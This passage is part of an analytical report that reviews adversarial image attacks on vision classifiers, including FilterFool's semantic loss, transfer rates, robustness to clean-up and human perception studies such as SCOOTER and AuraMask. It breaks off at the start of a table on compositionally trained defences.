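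For the log transformation, FilterFool's imitation has an SSIM of 0.99 with the filtered photograph. This is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because the filter changes so little. The filtered photograph and FilterFool's imitation each have an SSIM of 0.97 with the original.

### A loss that breeds of dog cannot satisfy

The ordinary adversarial loss, the logit gap in ACE and EdgeFool, falls below zero as soon as any other label wins, however similar that label is. The semantic adversarial loss first sorts the labels into groups. If s is the group that contains the original label, the loss is

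L_sem = (sum of max(0, z_i) over labels i in s) − (largest z_j over labels j outside s).

The sum includes every positive logit in the original group, so the attacker must lower them all. Negative logits count as zero because lowering them further wouldn't help the attack. The other term raises the highest logit outside the group, and the label it belongs to can change from round to round.

In this example, a classifier has four labels. Terrier and collie form the dog group, while cat and bus each have a group of their own. The photograph shows a terrier.

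| State of the image | Terrier | Collie | Cat | Bus | Ordinary loss | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Breeds swapped | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 10 |
| Cat wins | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Both dog logits negative | −1 | −2 | 6 | 1 | −7 | −6 |

In the "breeds swapped" row, the classifier's answer has changed from terrier to collie, so the ordinary loss is negative and the attacker can stop. The semantic loss has fallen only from (9 + 7) − 4 = 12 to (6 + 8) − 4 = 10, because lowering one breed's logit while raising the other's barely changes their sum. It turns negative only when the logit of a label outside the dog group exceeds the sum of the positive dog logits.

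This is stricter than the attack requires. If terrier and collie both had logits of 4 and cat had a logit of 6, the classifier would already classify the image as a cat, but the semantic loss would still be 8 − 6 = 2. With real ImageNet labels, the excess can be large. If 40 breeds each had a logit of 2 and a label outside the group had a logit of 10, the classifier would choose the outside label, but the loss would still be 80 − 10 = 70. The gradient therefore keeps pushing the image away from the whole group until training ends, even after the label has changed.

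### Eleven groups of labels

For ImageNet, Shamsabadi and colleagues use 11 groups derived from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 130 |
| Other mammals | 88 |
| Birds | 59 |
| Reptiles, fish, amphibians | 60 |
| Invertebrates | 61 |
| Food, plants, fungi | 63 |
| Devices | 172 |
| Structures, furnishing | 90 |
| Clothes, covering | 92 |
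| Implements, containers, miscellaneous objects | 117 |
| Vehicles | 68 |

An attacker can choose other groups to suit the purpose. For the private scenes used in the ColorFool tests, one group would contain 60 private kinds of place and the other would contain 305 other kinds. The attack would then succeed if the classifier put a private scene in the non-private group, which is what the owner of the photograph wants.

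The semantic success rate is the share of images whose predicted label moves to a different group. For images crafted on ResNet50, the rates were:

| Attack | ResNet50 (seen) | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 35.8% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| EdgeFool | 37.4% | 16.5% | 27.3% |
| SparseFool | 39.0% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| ColorFool | 40.0% | 17.0% | 38.0% |
| BIM | 40.5% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Hue shift | 40.6% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
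| LL-FGSM | 52.6% | 24.4% | 21.1% |
| P-FGSM | 89.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| LL-BIM | 96.9% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| FilterFool, log | 100% | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| FilterFool, gamma 0.5 | 99.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| FilterFool, linear detail 1 | 100% | 15.3% | 20.9% |
| FilterFool, non-linear detail | 100% | 22.1% | 28.7% |

Untargeted attacks without the new loss move about 40 per cent of photographs to another group on the seen classifier. This figure overstates their success, because the groups "devices" and "implements, containers" are hard to tell apart. Of the 1,214 photographs that BIM moved to another group, 235 moved between these two.

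FilterFool reaches 100 per cent mostly because of its semantic loss. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested FilterFool-c, a version that keeps the filter but uses the ordinary loss. With non-linear detail enhancement, it moved 1,137 of the 3,000 photographs (37.9 per cent) to another group, about the same as EdgeFool. The classifier still labelled 363 of the 390 dog photographs as dogs, compared with none when the semantic loss was used.

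An attacker also does not need a filter to change the group. LL-BIM reaches 96.9 per cent with norm-bounded noise because the least likely label for a terrier is seldom another dog. P-FGSM, which picks its targets at random, reaches 89.8 per cent. This is almost exactly the rate expected by chance, since a random wrong label would fall in a different group 89.7 per cent of the time with groups of these sizes. An attacker could also add the semantic loss to BIM, but the comparison does not include such an attack.

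The semantic loss does have an advantage over aiming at one unlikely label when the test covers the classifier's ten highest-scoring labels. On this stricter test, an attack succeeds only if none of the ten belongs to the original group. FilterFool with linear detail enhancement succeeds 95 per cent of the time and LL-BIM 58 per cent. The semantic loss pushes down all of the original group's labels, whereas raising a single label to the top leaves many of them just beneath it.

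ResNet50's top five labels include the correct one for only 2.6 per cent of the photographs altered by FilterFool with non-linear detail, compared with 81.4 per cent of those altered by FilterFool-c. The original prediction is missing even from the top hundred labels for 73 per cent of FilterFool's images on ResNet50, 80 per cent on ResNet18 and 93 per cent on AlexNet.

FilterFool can cause odd errors. ResNet50's five best guesses for one photograph of a Shetland sheepdog were all breeds of dog. After FilterFool, its top guess was "peacock" with non-linear detail enhancement, "spatula" with linear detail enhancement and "mask" with the log transformation. Less dramatically, non-linear detail enhancement moved 83 of the 390 dog photographs to "other mammals", more than to any other group. It also moved 158 of about 525 photographs of devices to "other mammals", perhaps because exaggerated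 texture can look like fur.

Semantic damage is measured without dividing labels into strict groups. It uses Wu–Palmer similarity, which places both labels in WordNet's tree of concepts and computes 2d_c / (d_1 + d_2), where d_1 and d_2 are the depths of the labels and d_c is the depth of their closest shared ancestor. Two breeds at depth 14 with an ancestor at depth 13 would score 0.93, while a breed at depth 14 and a vehicle at depth 10 with an ancestor at depth 4 would score 0.33. An attack counts as damaging if the score falls below a chosen threshold. By this measure too, FilterFool does more damage than the other untargeted attacks, but the attacks that aim at unlikely labels are also among the most damaging.

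### Transfer depends little on the seen classifier

FilterFool changes the seen classifier's label for at least 99.9 per cent of images with every filter. Its transfer rates, which count any change of label, are lower and vary widely between filters. Column headings list the seen classifier first and the unseen one second.

| Target filter | ResNet50 to ResNet18 | ResNet50 to AlexNet | ResNet18 to ResNet50 | ResNet18 to AlexNet | AlexNet to ResNet50 | AlexNet to ResNet18 |
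|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 16.8% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 19.1% | 15.4% | 20.5% |
| Gamma 0.5 | 29.2% | 40.2% | 23.7% | 41.4% | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Linear detail 1 | 30.3% | 40.2% | 24.5% | 40.2% | 23.7% | 31.6% |
| Non-linear detail | 40.7% | 52.3% | 33.1% | 53.2% | 32.4% | 40.3% |

FilterFool's log variant, a content-based attack, transfers no better than several norm-bounded attacks. SparseFool's images crafted on ResNet50 transfer practically as well, and P-FGSM transfers better to ResNet18. LL-FGSM transfers better than the log, gamma and linear detail variants to both unseen classifiers. The non-linear detail variant transfers better than LL-FGSM, but only to AlexNet. The hue shift transfers better than every FilterFool variant.

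The classifier the attacker trains against has little effect on how often the images mislead other classifiers. Images with non-linear detail mislead AlexNet in 52.3 per cent of cases when the attacker used ResNet50 and 53.2 per cent when the attacker used ResNet18. They mislead ResNet18 in about 40 per cent of cases, whether the attacker used its close relative ResNet50 or AlexNet, a much older design. Across all four filters and all three targets, switching the training classifier changes the rate by less than four percentage points, and usually by about one. By contrast, ColorFool's images mislead ResNet18 less than half as often when crafted on AlexNet as when crafted on ResNet50.

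If FilterFool's training found weaknesses that networks share, one would expect the two ResNets to share more of them with each other than with AlexNet. The rates are instead fairly even, which looks more like a general disturbance whose effect depends on the filter and on how sensitive the unseen classifier is. LL-BIM's rates are nearly as even, so this pattern alone does not show that the filter is the cause. The proper control would be to apply the filter without adversarial training.

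### What the plain filter does alone

Shamsabadi and colleagues measured how often the ordinary filters change ResNet50's prediction:

| Plain filter | Labels changed on ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Log transformation | 6% |
| Non-linear detail enhancement | 29% |
| Gamma correction, γ = 5 | 39% |
| Linear detail enhancement, α = 5 | 51% |

On ResNet50 as the seen classifier, the adversarial part of FilterFool clearly does most of the work. It lifts the log transformation from 6 to 100 per cent while leaving the similarity to the original photograph at 0.97. On unseen classifiers the balance could be different. For ResNet18 and AlexNet the plain-filter rates appear only as plotted curves, without figures. But ResNet50 is itself an unseen classifier for images crafted on the other two, and there the control exists:

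| Target filter | Plain filter | FilterFool, crafted on ResNet18 | FilterFool, crafted on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6% | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| Non-linear detail | 29% | 33.1% | 32.4% |

With non-linear detail, the plain filter achieves nearly nine tenths of FilterFool's transfer rate, and adversarial training adds about four percentage points. With the log transformation, it adds about nine points, more than doubling a low rate. LL-BIM, which adds noise without a filter, misleads ResNet50 in 12.9 and 11.7 per cent of cases when crafted on the same two classifiers. So the part of FilterFool's change that is not the filter transfers roughly as poorly as ordinary noise.

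The results for changes of group are similar. The plain non-linear filter changed the group that ResNet50 assigned to 403 of the 3,000 photographs, or 13.4 per cent. FilterFool images imitating the same filter changed the group for 17.3 per cent when crafted on ResNet18 and 14.8 per cent when crafted on AlexNet.

The subtraction is only approximate. A learned perturbation may cancel the filter's effect on some photographs while adding errors on others, so the net gain of four points could combine larger gains and losses. The subtraction also covers only two of the filters. The plain rates of 39 and 51 per cent were measured at much stronger settings than the γ = 0.5 and α = 1 in the transfer table, and comparing them directly with the table's rates would make the adversarial part look counterproductive.

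An attacker can change many labels just by using a strong filter. Plain sharpening with α = 5, applied with no knowledge of any classifier, changes ResNet50's label more often than any attack in the comparison that was crafted on another network. The most successful of those attacks, the hue shift crafted on ResNet18, reaches 42.2 per cent. Sharpening at this setting multiplies fine texture by six, so the result may look harsh. Still, the transfer rate of a filter-like attack is hard to interpret without the rate for the same filter applied without adversarial training.

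The variants differ in their stopping thresholds as well as their filters. Looser thresholds do not consistently give higher transfer rates, though they might leave more room for adversarial changes that transfer. Gamma correction has the strictest threshold and linear detail enhancement one of the loosest, yet their transfer rates are almost the same. The log transformation has a threshold between theirs and transfers worst. It is also the filter that affects the classifier least when applied on its own.

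Shamsabadi and colleagues also report that transfer rises with the strength of the filter, and they attribute FilterFool's transfer to perturbations larger than those of norm-bounded attacks. They found that both FilterFool and the plain filters usually change pixels more than the norm-bounded attacks do, but less than ColorFool and the hue shift. Their explanation is close to the one in this report, except that much of the larger change comes from the filter itself and would occur without an attack.

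Shamsabadi and colleagues credit the semantic loss with an 8 per cent improvement in transfer over FilterFool-c. They reason that an unseen classifier may not assign the distant label that the seen one does, but may still switch to a label similar to the original, which counts as a change. This gain may also account for most of FilterFool's lead over EdgeFool (five points on ResNet18 and one on AlexNet), since EdgeFool uses the same kind of sharpening with the ordinary loss.

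### Clean-up at different strengths

The following success rates are for ResNet50 after the usual clean-up steps. The figures for α = 2 and 5 and γ = 1.5 and 2 come from another version of the paper, in which Shamsabadi and colleagues tried more settings.

| Target filter | 7 bits | 3 bits | Median 3×3 | JPEG 100 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.9% | 41.3% | 42.8% | 96.5% | 33.0% |
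| Gamma 0.5 | 99.7% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 96.0% | 41.8% |
| Gamma 1.5 | 100% | 42.5% | 43.7% | 97.2% | 33.6% |
| Gamma 2 | 100% | 48.5% | 46.3% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Non-linear detail | 100% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 99.0% | 54.1% |
| Linear detail 1 | 100% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Linear detail 2 | 100% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 49.9% |
| Linear detail 5 | 100% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 99.4% | 70.9% |

Mild clean-up with JPEG compression at quality 100 undoes at most 4 per cent of FilterFool's successes, far fewer than ColorFool's, because the semantic loss pushes the image well past the point where its label first changes. LL-BIM and P-FGSM survive this setting just as well, so FilterFool's advantage over ColorFool comes from where the attack stops, not from the filter.

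The filters' success rates diverge under stronger clean-up. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the log variant succeeds on 33.0 per cent of images, compared with 40.2 for BIM, and does worse than every other attack in the comparison except SparseFool. It also succeeds less often than BIM on ResNet18 (45.0 against 53.3 per cent), but more often on AlexNet (74.6 against 65.3). On ResNet50, ColorFool and the hue shift both do better at this quality than every FilterFool variant except linear detail at α = 5.

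The log transformation brightens an image smoothly, so it very likely survives compression and median filtering. But on its own it changes the label on only 6 per cent of photographs. The rest of FilterFool's success comes from small learned deviations, which are apparently as fragile as other fine noise. This would explain why FilterFool does worse than BIM after compression, even though it follows the content of the picture and looks like a smooth filter.

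Linear detail enhancement shows the effect of filter strength most clearly because its rows differ only in α. Raising α from 1 to 5 increases the success rate from 41.3 to 70.9 per cent after JPEG 50, and from 53.7 to 79.0 per cent after the median filter. At α = 5, FilterFool withstands all five of these steps better than ColorFool and the hue shift do. But sharpening at that strength changes 51 per cent of labels even without an attack, and compression would add errors of its own. The comparison does not include photographs that were sharpened without an attack and then put through the same steps, so the share of the 70.9 per cent due to the attack is unknown.

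### The adversarially trained network

The ResNet50 trained on BIM images is harder for every attack to fool. Shamsabadi and colleagues name ColorFool, the hue shift and FilterFool's gamma correction variant as still succeeding more than half the time. They give results for the other three FilterFool variants only in a plot.

The gamma result is surprising given the transfer table, where images darkened with γ = 0.5 and crafted on the ordinary ResNet50 change the label in only 29.2 per cent of cases on ResNet18 and 40.2 per cent on AlexNet, both undefended. The adversarially trained network errs more often than these, so it is probably sensitive to darkening itself, much as the defended CIFAR-10 network was to hue shifts. Training on small noise does not teach a network that a dim photograph shows the same object as a bright one. Again, there is no figure for how often plain darkening changes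 this network's label.

### Three old classifiers

AlexNet dates from 2012 and the two ResNets from 2016, so all three were at least five years old when Shamsabadi and colleagues published the final paper in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2021. The transfer results also cover very few pairs of networks and no vision transformer.

FilterFool appears not to have been independently replicated on newer classifiers. Warnecke and Rieck cite the earlier EdgeFool work as related to their edge filters, but they do not rerun it, and the networks in their own 2026 tests are no more recent. The closest evidence comes from GLoFool, which Cavallaro co-wrote. Its images rarely transferred from ResNet18 to the much stronger ConvNeXt-L. GLoFool is a different kind of attack, so this result does not directly apply to FilterFool, but it gives reason to doubt that a transfer rate of 40 or 50 per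 cent between older networks would hold against a modern one.

The plain filters may also change the labels of newer classifiers less often. If a current model changed its label on 5 per cent of sharpened photographs instead of 29 per cent, most of the transfer that FilterFool owes to sharpening would disappear. Researchers could check this by filtering a set of photographs and counting the labels that change, without an attack or access to the model's internals.

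## Whether people notice the changes

A claim that people do not notice an adversarial change can mean three different things. The strictest is that a viewer who has both the altered image and the original cannot tell them apart. Another is that the altered image looks like a photograph someone has put through an ordinary filter. The third is that it looks unmodified, so a viewer who sees it alone has no reason to think anyone has edited it.

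The photograph darkened by gamma correction fails the first standard but meets the filter standard by construction. Whether it looks unmodified depends on the scene and the viewer, since some people will take it for a dull day and others will recognise the edit. Filter-like attacks give up on matching the original, so the studies that bear on them test the other two standards:

| Study | What participants saw | What they had to judge | Standard |
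|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | A change growing stronger on a photograph they had seen untouched | When they could just see it | Matches the original |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | A FilterFool image, the plainly filtered version and the original | Whether the two filtered images differed | Ordinary filter, in part |
| Bhattad and colleagues | One untouched and one altered image | Which was realistic | Looks unmodified |
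| Fazlija and colleagues | One image at a time | How modified it seemed | Looks unmodified |

### FilterFool beside the plain filter

For their panel, Shamsabadi and colleagues ranked the 3,000 FilterFool images for each filter by SSIM with the plainly filtered versions. They split each ranking into low, middle and high groups and drew five images at random from each, for a total of 15 images for each of the four filters. They used γ = 0.5 for gamma correction and α = 1 for linear detail enhancement.

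The 33 observers saw each pair of filtered images with the original for 7 seconds, then answered yes or no to "Are there any differences between these two filtered images?" On average, 83.4 per cent of the answers were no, with a spread of 9.8 percentage points. A third of the images came from the group with the lowest SSIM, so the result does not depend on the best imitations.

About one answer in six still reported a difference. That share is hard to interpret because the paper mentions no control pairs of identical images. People looking for differences sometimes report ones that aren't there, and people who are bored or rushed miss real ones. The paper also gives a single rate for all four filters combined, although the log transformation has a much stricter stopping threshold than detail enhancement.

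The panel tested only how faithfully FilterFool copies its target filter. Nobody asked the observers whether the photographs looked natural or whether they would have suspected an edit, and even a perfect copy of a harsh sharpening filter looks harsh. However, direct comparison with the plain filter is a demanding test, because someone who sees the image online has no plainly filtered version to compare it with.

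### Picking the realistic photograph

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv, the attack that steers a colourisation network, with 598 online workers. One untouched and one altered image appeared for three seconds, and the worker picked the realistic one. Workers who could not tell the difference would pick the altered image half the time. The researchers also tested BIM noise at its usual size and at two much larger sizes:

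| Attack | Largest change to a pixel value, on average | Workers picked the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 13 levels | 49.7% |
| BIM, enlarged | 54 levels | 35.5% |
| BIM, enlarged further | 88 levels | 33.2% |
| cAdv, hints from eight colour clusters | 108 levels | 47.6% |
| cAdv, hints from four | 114 levels | 47.3% |
| cAdv, hints from two | 125 levels | 43.7% |

Smooth recolouring passed far more often than noise with a smaller maximum change. The comparison is slightly unfair to BIM, because its enlarged noise put images at a greater l_2 distance from the originals than recolouring did.

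The test was also not very sensitive. Noise that moves some values by 88 levels should be easy to see, yet workers judged it the realistic choice a third of the time. One reason may be that they were often comparing two different photographs. The study used 200 altered images but 600 distinct pairs, which suggests that each altered image appeared with several partners. Workers also picked BIM images of mergansers (a kind of duck) 75 per cent of the time and BIM images of photocopiers only 27 per cent. The noise was faint in both cases, so this gap would be hard to explain if each image had appeared beside its own original. Many workers apparently chose the nicer subject, which would pull every attack's average towards 50 per cent.

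### One image at a time

SCOOTER, a framework by Fazlija and colleagues, has much stricter controls. Its main results come from 346 participants in six experiments, one for each attack. Everyone first had to read the digits in five colour-blindness images and then spot the edited image in at least five of six pairs.

Each participant then rated 106 images on the scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). Fifty were untouched photographs and 50 were adversarial images from the attack under test, drawn at random, so a participant did not usually see both versions of the same picture. The other six were attention checks: three photographs with severe, obvious damage and three images containing a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Failing two or more disqualified the participant. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 gave usable ratings, 17 failed the colour test,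 16 failed the comprehension check and 5 failed the attention checks.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that altered and untouched images differ by more than a set margin and requires the data to rule this out. For instance, with a margin of 0.2 and untouched images averaging 0.90, the data must rule out both an average below 0.70 and one above 1.10 for the altered images, each at the 5 per cent level. An ordinary significance test would not have been suitable because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small.

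They based the margin on their first three experiments. For each attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of untouched photographs varied between groups. In the experiment with the widest range, the average ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or just under 0.2 either side of the midpoint. An attack therefore passes if the average rating of its images differs from that of untouched photographs by no more than the rating of untouched photographs varies between groups.

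The attacks targeted the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench, which had been adversarially trained against noise within 4/255. The study used 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this network labelled correctly with high confidence. Fazlija and colleagues inspected them by hand and removed or cropped any that already had watermarks, borders, filters or other visible edits.

### Attacks that use image generators

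Of the six attacks, the hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change colours. The other three use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

DiffAttack encodes the photograph into the model's compact internal representation and adjusts that representation until the classifier mislabels the image. To preserve the layout, it uses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the picture relate to one another and to words.

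AdvPP draws images from the product of two probability distributions. One favours images that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label, and the other images that keep the meaning of the original.

ACA finds the point in the model's internal space that corresponds to the photograph. Starting there, it searches the natural-looking pictures the model can produce for one that the classifier mislabels.

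### Ratings and success rates

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The success rates in the table are for the robust ResNet-50, and the ratings cover only images that misled it.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Untouched images, same experiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | +0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | +0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | +0.92 | 1.98 |
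| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | +1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | +0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | +1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap, AdvPP's, is more than five times the margin, so none of the attacks came close to meeting it. Untouched photographs averaged about +0.9 in most experiments rather than +2, presumably because people who expect edited pictures also suspect real ones. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants trusted the real photographs even less and took about 8 seconds per image instead of 6. Fazlija and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these attacks were harder to spot.

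Natural Color Fool takes its colours from real photographs, yet it received the lowest rating. Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as strongly tinted all over. By their description, cAdv leaves distinct patches of colour, and the hue shift tends towards a subtler grey. DiffAttack produces textures that are too smooth and garbles writing. AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, and ACA effectively makes a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

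The same researchers conclude that an attack's success against the classifier does not correlate with its imperceptibility, but their table suggests a trade-off. Ranking the six attacks by success rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how modified their images seemed, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Six attacks are too few to be conclusive, but a seventh experiment fits the pattern. It tested an attack that crafts its images on a group of other networks and uses the smallest change that also misleads a set of held-out ones. This attack misled the robust ResNet-50 on only 3.6 per cent of photographs. Its images averaged −0.52, against +0.49 for untouched ones, and it also failed the test.

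Part of the trade-off may come from which images people rated. AdvPP succeeded on only 241 photographs, probably those that needed the least change, while Natural Color Fool succeeded on more than 2,700. If participants had rated only the 241 easiest images from each attack, the gaps might have been more similar.

Within each attack, images with more noticeable changes transferred little or no better to other classifiers. Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of four ordinary classifiers each image also misled and compared this count with the image's average rating. The correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.08. The strongest was for DiffAttack, where images that misled more classifiers seemed slightly more modified.

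### How far the verdict reaches

cAdv's poor rating contrasts sharply with its 47 per cent in the earlier study. The SCOOTER test is more sensitive, but its attack also faced a harder classifier. Bhattad and colleagues had attacked an ordinary ResNet50, which gives way to smaller changes. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes the same effect for noise, where attacks that succeed reliably against robust networks leave visible artefacts. Fazlija and colleagues accept that the robust network may explain why their cAdv and Natural Color Fool images look more altered than the examples in the original papers, though they add that the authors of those papers may have picked flattering examples.

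This matters most for attacks that stop at the first success. The hue shift, for example, allows larger saturation changes with each failed try, so a classifier that takes more tries to fool is also shown a more distorted image. The explanation fits Natural Color Fool less well, because that attack makes large colour changes against any classifier and keeps whichever change best misleads the classifier.

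For filter-like attacks, the instructions are a bigger problem. Participants learned that Instagram and Snapchat filters, partial recolouring, conversion to grey and unusually sharp edges count as modification. The comprehension check included pictures edited with an online filter program, so everyone who entered the main study had shown some skill at spotting such edits. Correct answers could also earn them a place on a leaderboard. An attack that looked exactly like an Instagram filter ought to fail under these rules, even though it would meet the filter standard.

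SCOOTER did not test FilterFool, EdgeFool, ColorFool or Adversarial Color Enhancement. FilterFool's log transformation changes a photograph so little that its images might pass as unmodified, especially among ImageNet's unevenly lit pictures. Observers would probably notice strong sharpening, since SCOOTER's instructions included an example of it. FilterFool's panel judged images crafted against ordinary classifiers. To fool a robust classifier, the attack might have to depart further from its target filter, and observers would then see differences more often.

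A direct test of the filter standard would mix ordinary filtered photographs with adversarially filtered ones, show them to people one at a time, and ask whether each had been altered beyond the filter. Neither FilterFool's panel nor SCOOTER did this.

The participants also differed from typical viewers in other ways. Their median age was 29, South Africans were overrepresented, and their screens varied. These differences are unlikely to overturn the result, because the gap stayed well above 0.2 in every age group and for both sexes.

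### Scores in place of people

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215, so most researchers rely on automatic measures of image quality. Fazlija and colleagues checked eight of these measures against their participants' ratings. They ranked the six attacks on each measure, gave five points to the best and none to the worst, and added up the points. They also had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can read images, rate every image using the same instructions as the participants.

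| Attack | People | GPT-4o | Automatic measures, points out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | +0.50 | 17 |
| Hue shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 21 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 31 |

Natural Color Fool, the most noticeable attack, came first by a wide margin on the automatic measures. Most of these measures compare whole collections of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the average and spread of a neural network's internal features for the altered images with those for the originals. A lower distance is better, and Natural Color Fool scored 147, compared with 1,865 for AdvPP.

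The size of the collections may explain much of that difference. Natural Color Fool succeeded on more than nine tenths of the originals, while AdvPP succeeded on fewer than one in twelve, so its collection left out many subjects. The distance would be large for such a small selection even if the pictures were unaltered. The attack that misleads the classifier most often therefore has an advantage unrelated to how its images look.

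Measures that compare each altered image with its own original avoid this problem, but they did only a little better. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15. TOPIQ, a trained network, was the most consistent, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.15 for the other four attacks. SSIM had the lowest correlation for the hue shift, at 0.07. This is a reason for caution about FilterFool's high SSIM scores, although those scores measure similarity to a filtered picture, not whether the picture looks unmodified.

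The scores and the participants' judgements can be expected to disagree somewhat, because a score computed from the original measures distance from it, while the participants never had the original to compare. NIMA, the network that Shamsabadi and colleagues used to assess ColorFool, doesn't need the original, but it predicts which pictures people prefer, and people often prefer photographs that they know someone has edited.

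GPT-4o came closer to the human ratings than the combined automatic score. It gave positive ratings to 95.8 per cent of the untouched photographs and negative ones to between 89 and 95 per cent of the images from the colour attacks and DiffAttack. It did much worse on the other two diffusion attacks, giving negative ratings to 61.4 per cent of ACA's images and only 29.5 per cent of AdvPP's. Rating every image from an attack would cost at most about $5, so a model of this kind can serve as a first screen. It may detect crude recolouring, but a good score does not mean people would find the image convincing. The study tested only GPT-4o, so newer models may do better or worse.

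### Visible but acceptable

People who filter their own photographs do not need the change to go unnoticed, as long as they like the result. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AuraMask* by training networks to stop face recognition software from matching a person's photographs while imitating one of 40 Instagram filters. The loss combines both aims, as FilterFool's does, but a trained AuraMask network works on any photograph in a single pass.

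In two rounds of 315 people each, participants saw an original face beside one altered version, which they knew had been altered for privacy. They rated how acceptable the altered version was on an eight-question scale. Four of the versions imitated the filters Moon, Nashville, Dogpatch and Sutro. Two came from Fawkes and LowKey, older tools that add noise meant to be invisible. A control group saw an unaltered copy instead.

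Participants found the Moon filter, which turns the photograph black and white, the most acceptable of the altered versions, although it was the furthest from the original by the researchers' similarity measure. LowKey, a noise tool, was the closest to the original and among the least acceptable. Moon scored higher than both noise tools in both rounds. The other filters did so less consistently, and in the second round none of them scored significantly above LowKey.

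In a second task, participants picked up to three of 14 versions that they would feel comfortable using on their own photographs. They picked most of the imitated filters more often than the noise tools, but picked two, 1977 and Sierra, less often. All the pictures showed strangers, and people may be fussier about their own faces.

Every participant saw the original alongside the altered image, so the study does not show that a viewer would fail to notice the attack. Participants also saw only the weaker form of AuraMask, which Lagogiannis and colleagues trained against a single recognition system, ArcFace. They left out a stronger form, trained against both ArcFace and VGGFace2, because it sometimes altered noses or left ghostly shapes around the head. The next table gives the share of altered faces that each system still matched to the original photograph. Neither form of AuraMask was trained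 against Facenet.

| Version | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | Facenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, trained against ArcFace (shown to participants) | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Moon, trained against both (not shown) | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |

The version participants liked best hardly protects anyone from a system it was not trained on, and on Facenet it does worse than LowKey's noise. Participants did not rate the version that transfers well, which has distortions the researchers expected people to dislike.

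## Training and certifying classifiers against filter-like changes

Most of the defences that the colour and filter attacks bypassed were designed to stop small noise. A defender can instead train a classifier on filter-like changes, or prove that no such change within a given range can alter the label it assigns to an image.

### What an l_p defence leaves out

A defence starts from a threat model, which defines the set N(x) of altered versions of each image x that the attacker may use. Adversarial training lowers the classifier's worst-case loss over that set. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an attacker "unforeseen" if the attacker's set contains the defender's set plus additional images. Even perfect accuracy on the defender's set does not guarantee any accuracy on the additional images.

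The gamma correction described earlier lowers a value of 128 to 64, far outside an l_infinity limit of 8 levels. Turning pure red halfway round the colour wheel gives cyan and changes all three of the pixel's values by 255.

Raising the limit to cover these changes would not work. The gamma example requires a limit of 64 levels, which would also let an attacker turn any photograph with pixel values between 64 and 192 into a blank grey rectangle, from which no classifier can recover a label. The defender therefore needs a set of allowed images that includes the darkened photograph but not the grey rectangle.

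### Training on the edits themselves

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, list the permitted edits and train on the worst combination of them:

| Change | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any turn of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Add or subtract up to 0.2 of full scale (51 levels) |
| Contrast | Multiply pixel values by 0.7 to 1.3 |
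| Rotation | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| l_infinity noise | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Their composite adversarial attack tunes one edit at a time, applying BIM's rule to the edit's strength δ instead of to the pixels:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂J/∂δ)).

In the tests, brightness moves in steps of 0.05. If brightening keeps raising the loss, a shift that starts at 0.03 goes to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18, then stops at the limit of 0.20.

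The order of the edits matters too. A pixel at 0.5 becomes (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91 if the brightness change comes first, and 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85 if the contrast change comes first. Six changes have 720 possible orders. To avoid trying them all, the attacker keeps a table of weights, with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each change. The attacker blends the edited images according to these weights, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the table. The attacker then updates the weights, rescales them so that every row and column adds up to 1, and reads the best order from the table.

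Generalised adversarial training (GAT) minimises the classifier's average loss on the resulting images. Hsiung and colleagues start from a network already trained against noise, because training from scratch was unstable. On ImageNet, where they used random orders to save time, training took about three days on 64 GPUs. These are the accuracies of three ResNet50s on ImageNet:

| Training | Untouched | Hue | Brightness | Noise | Five edits together | Five edits and noise |
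|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
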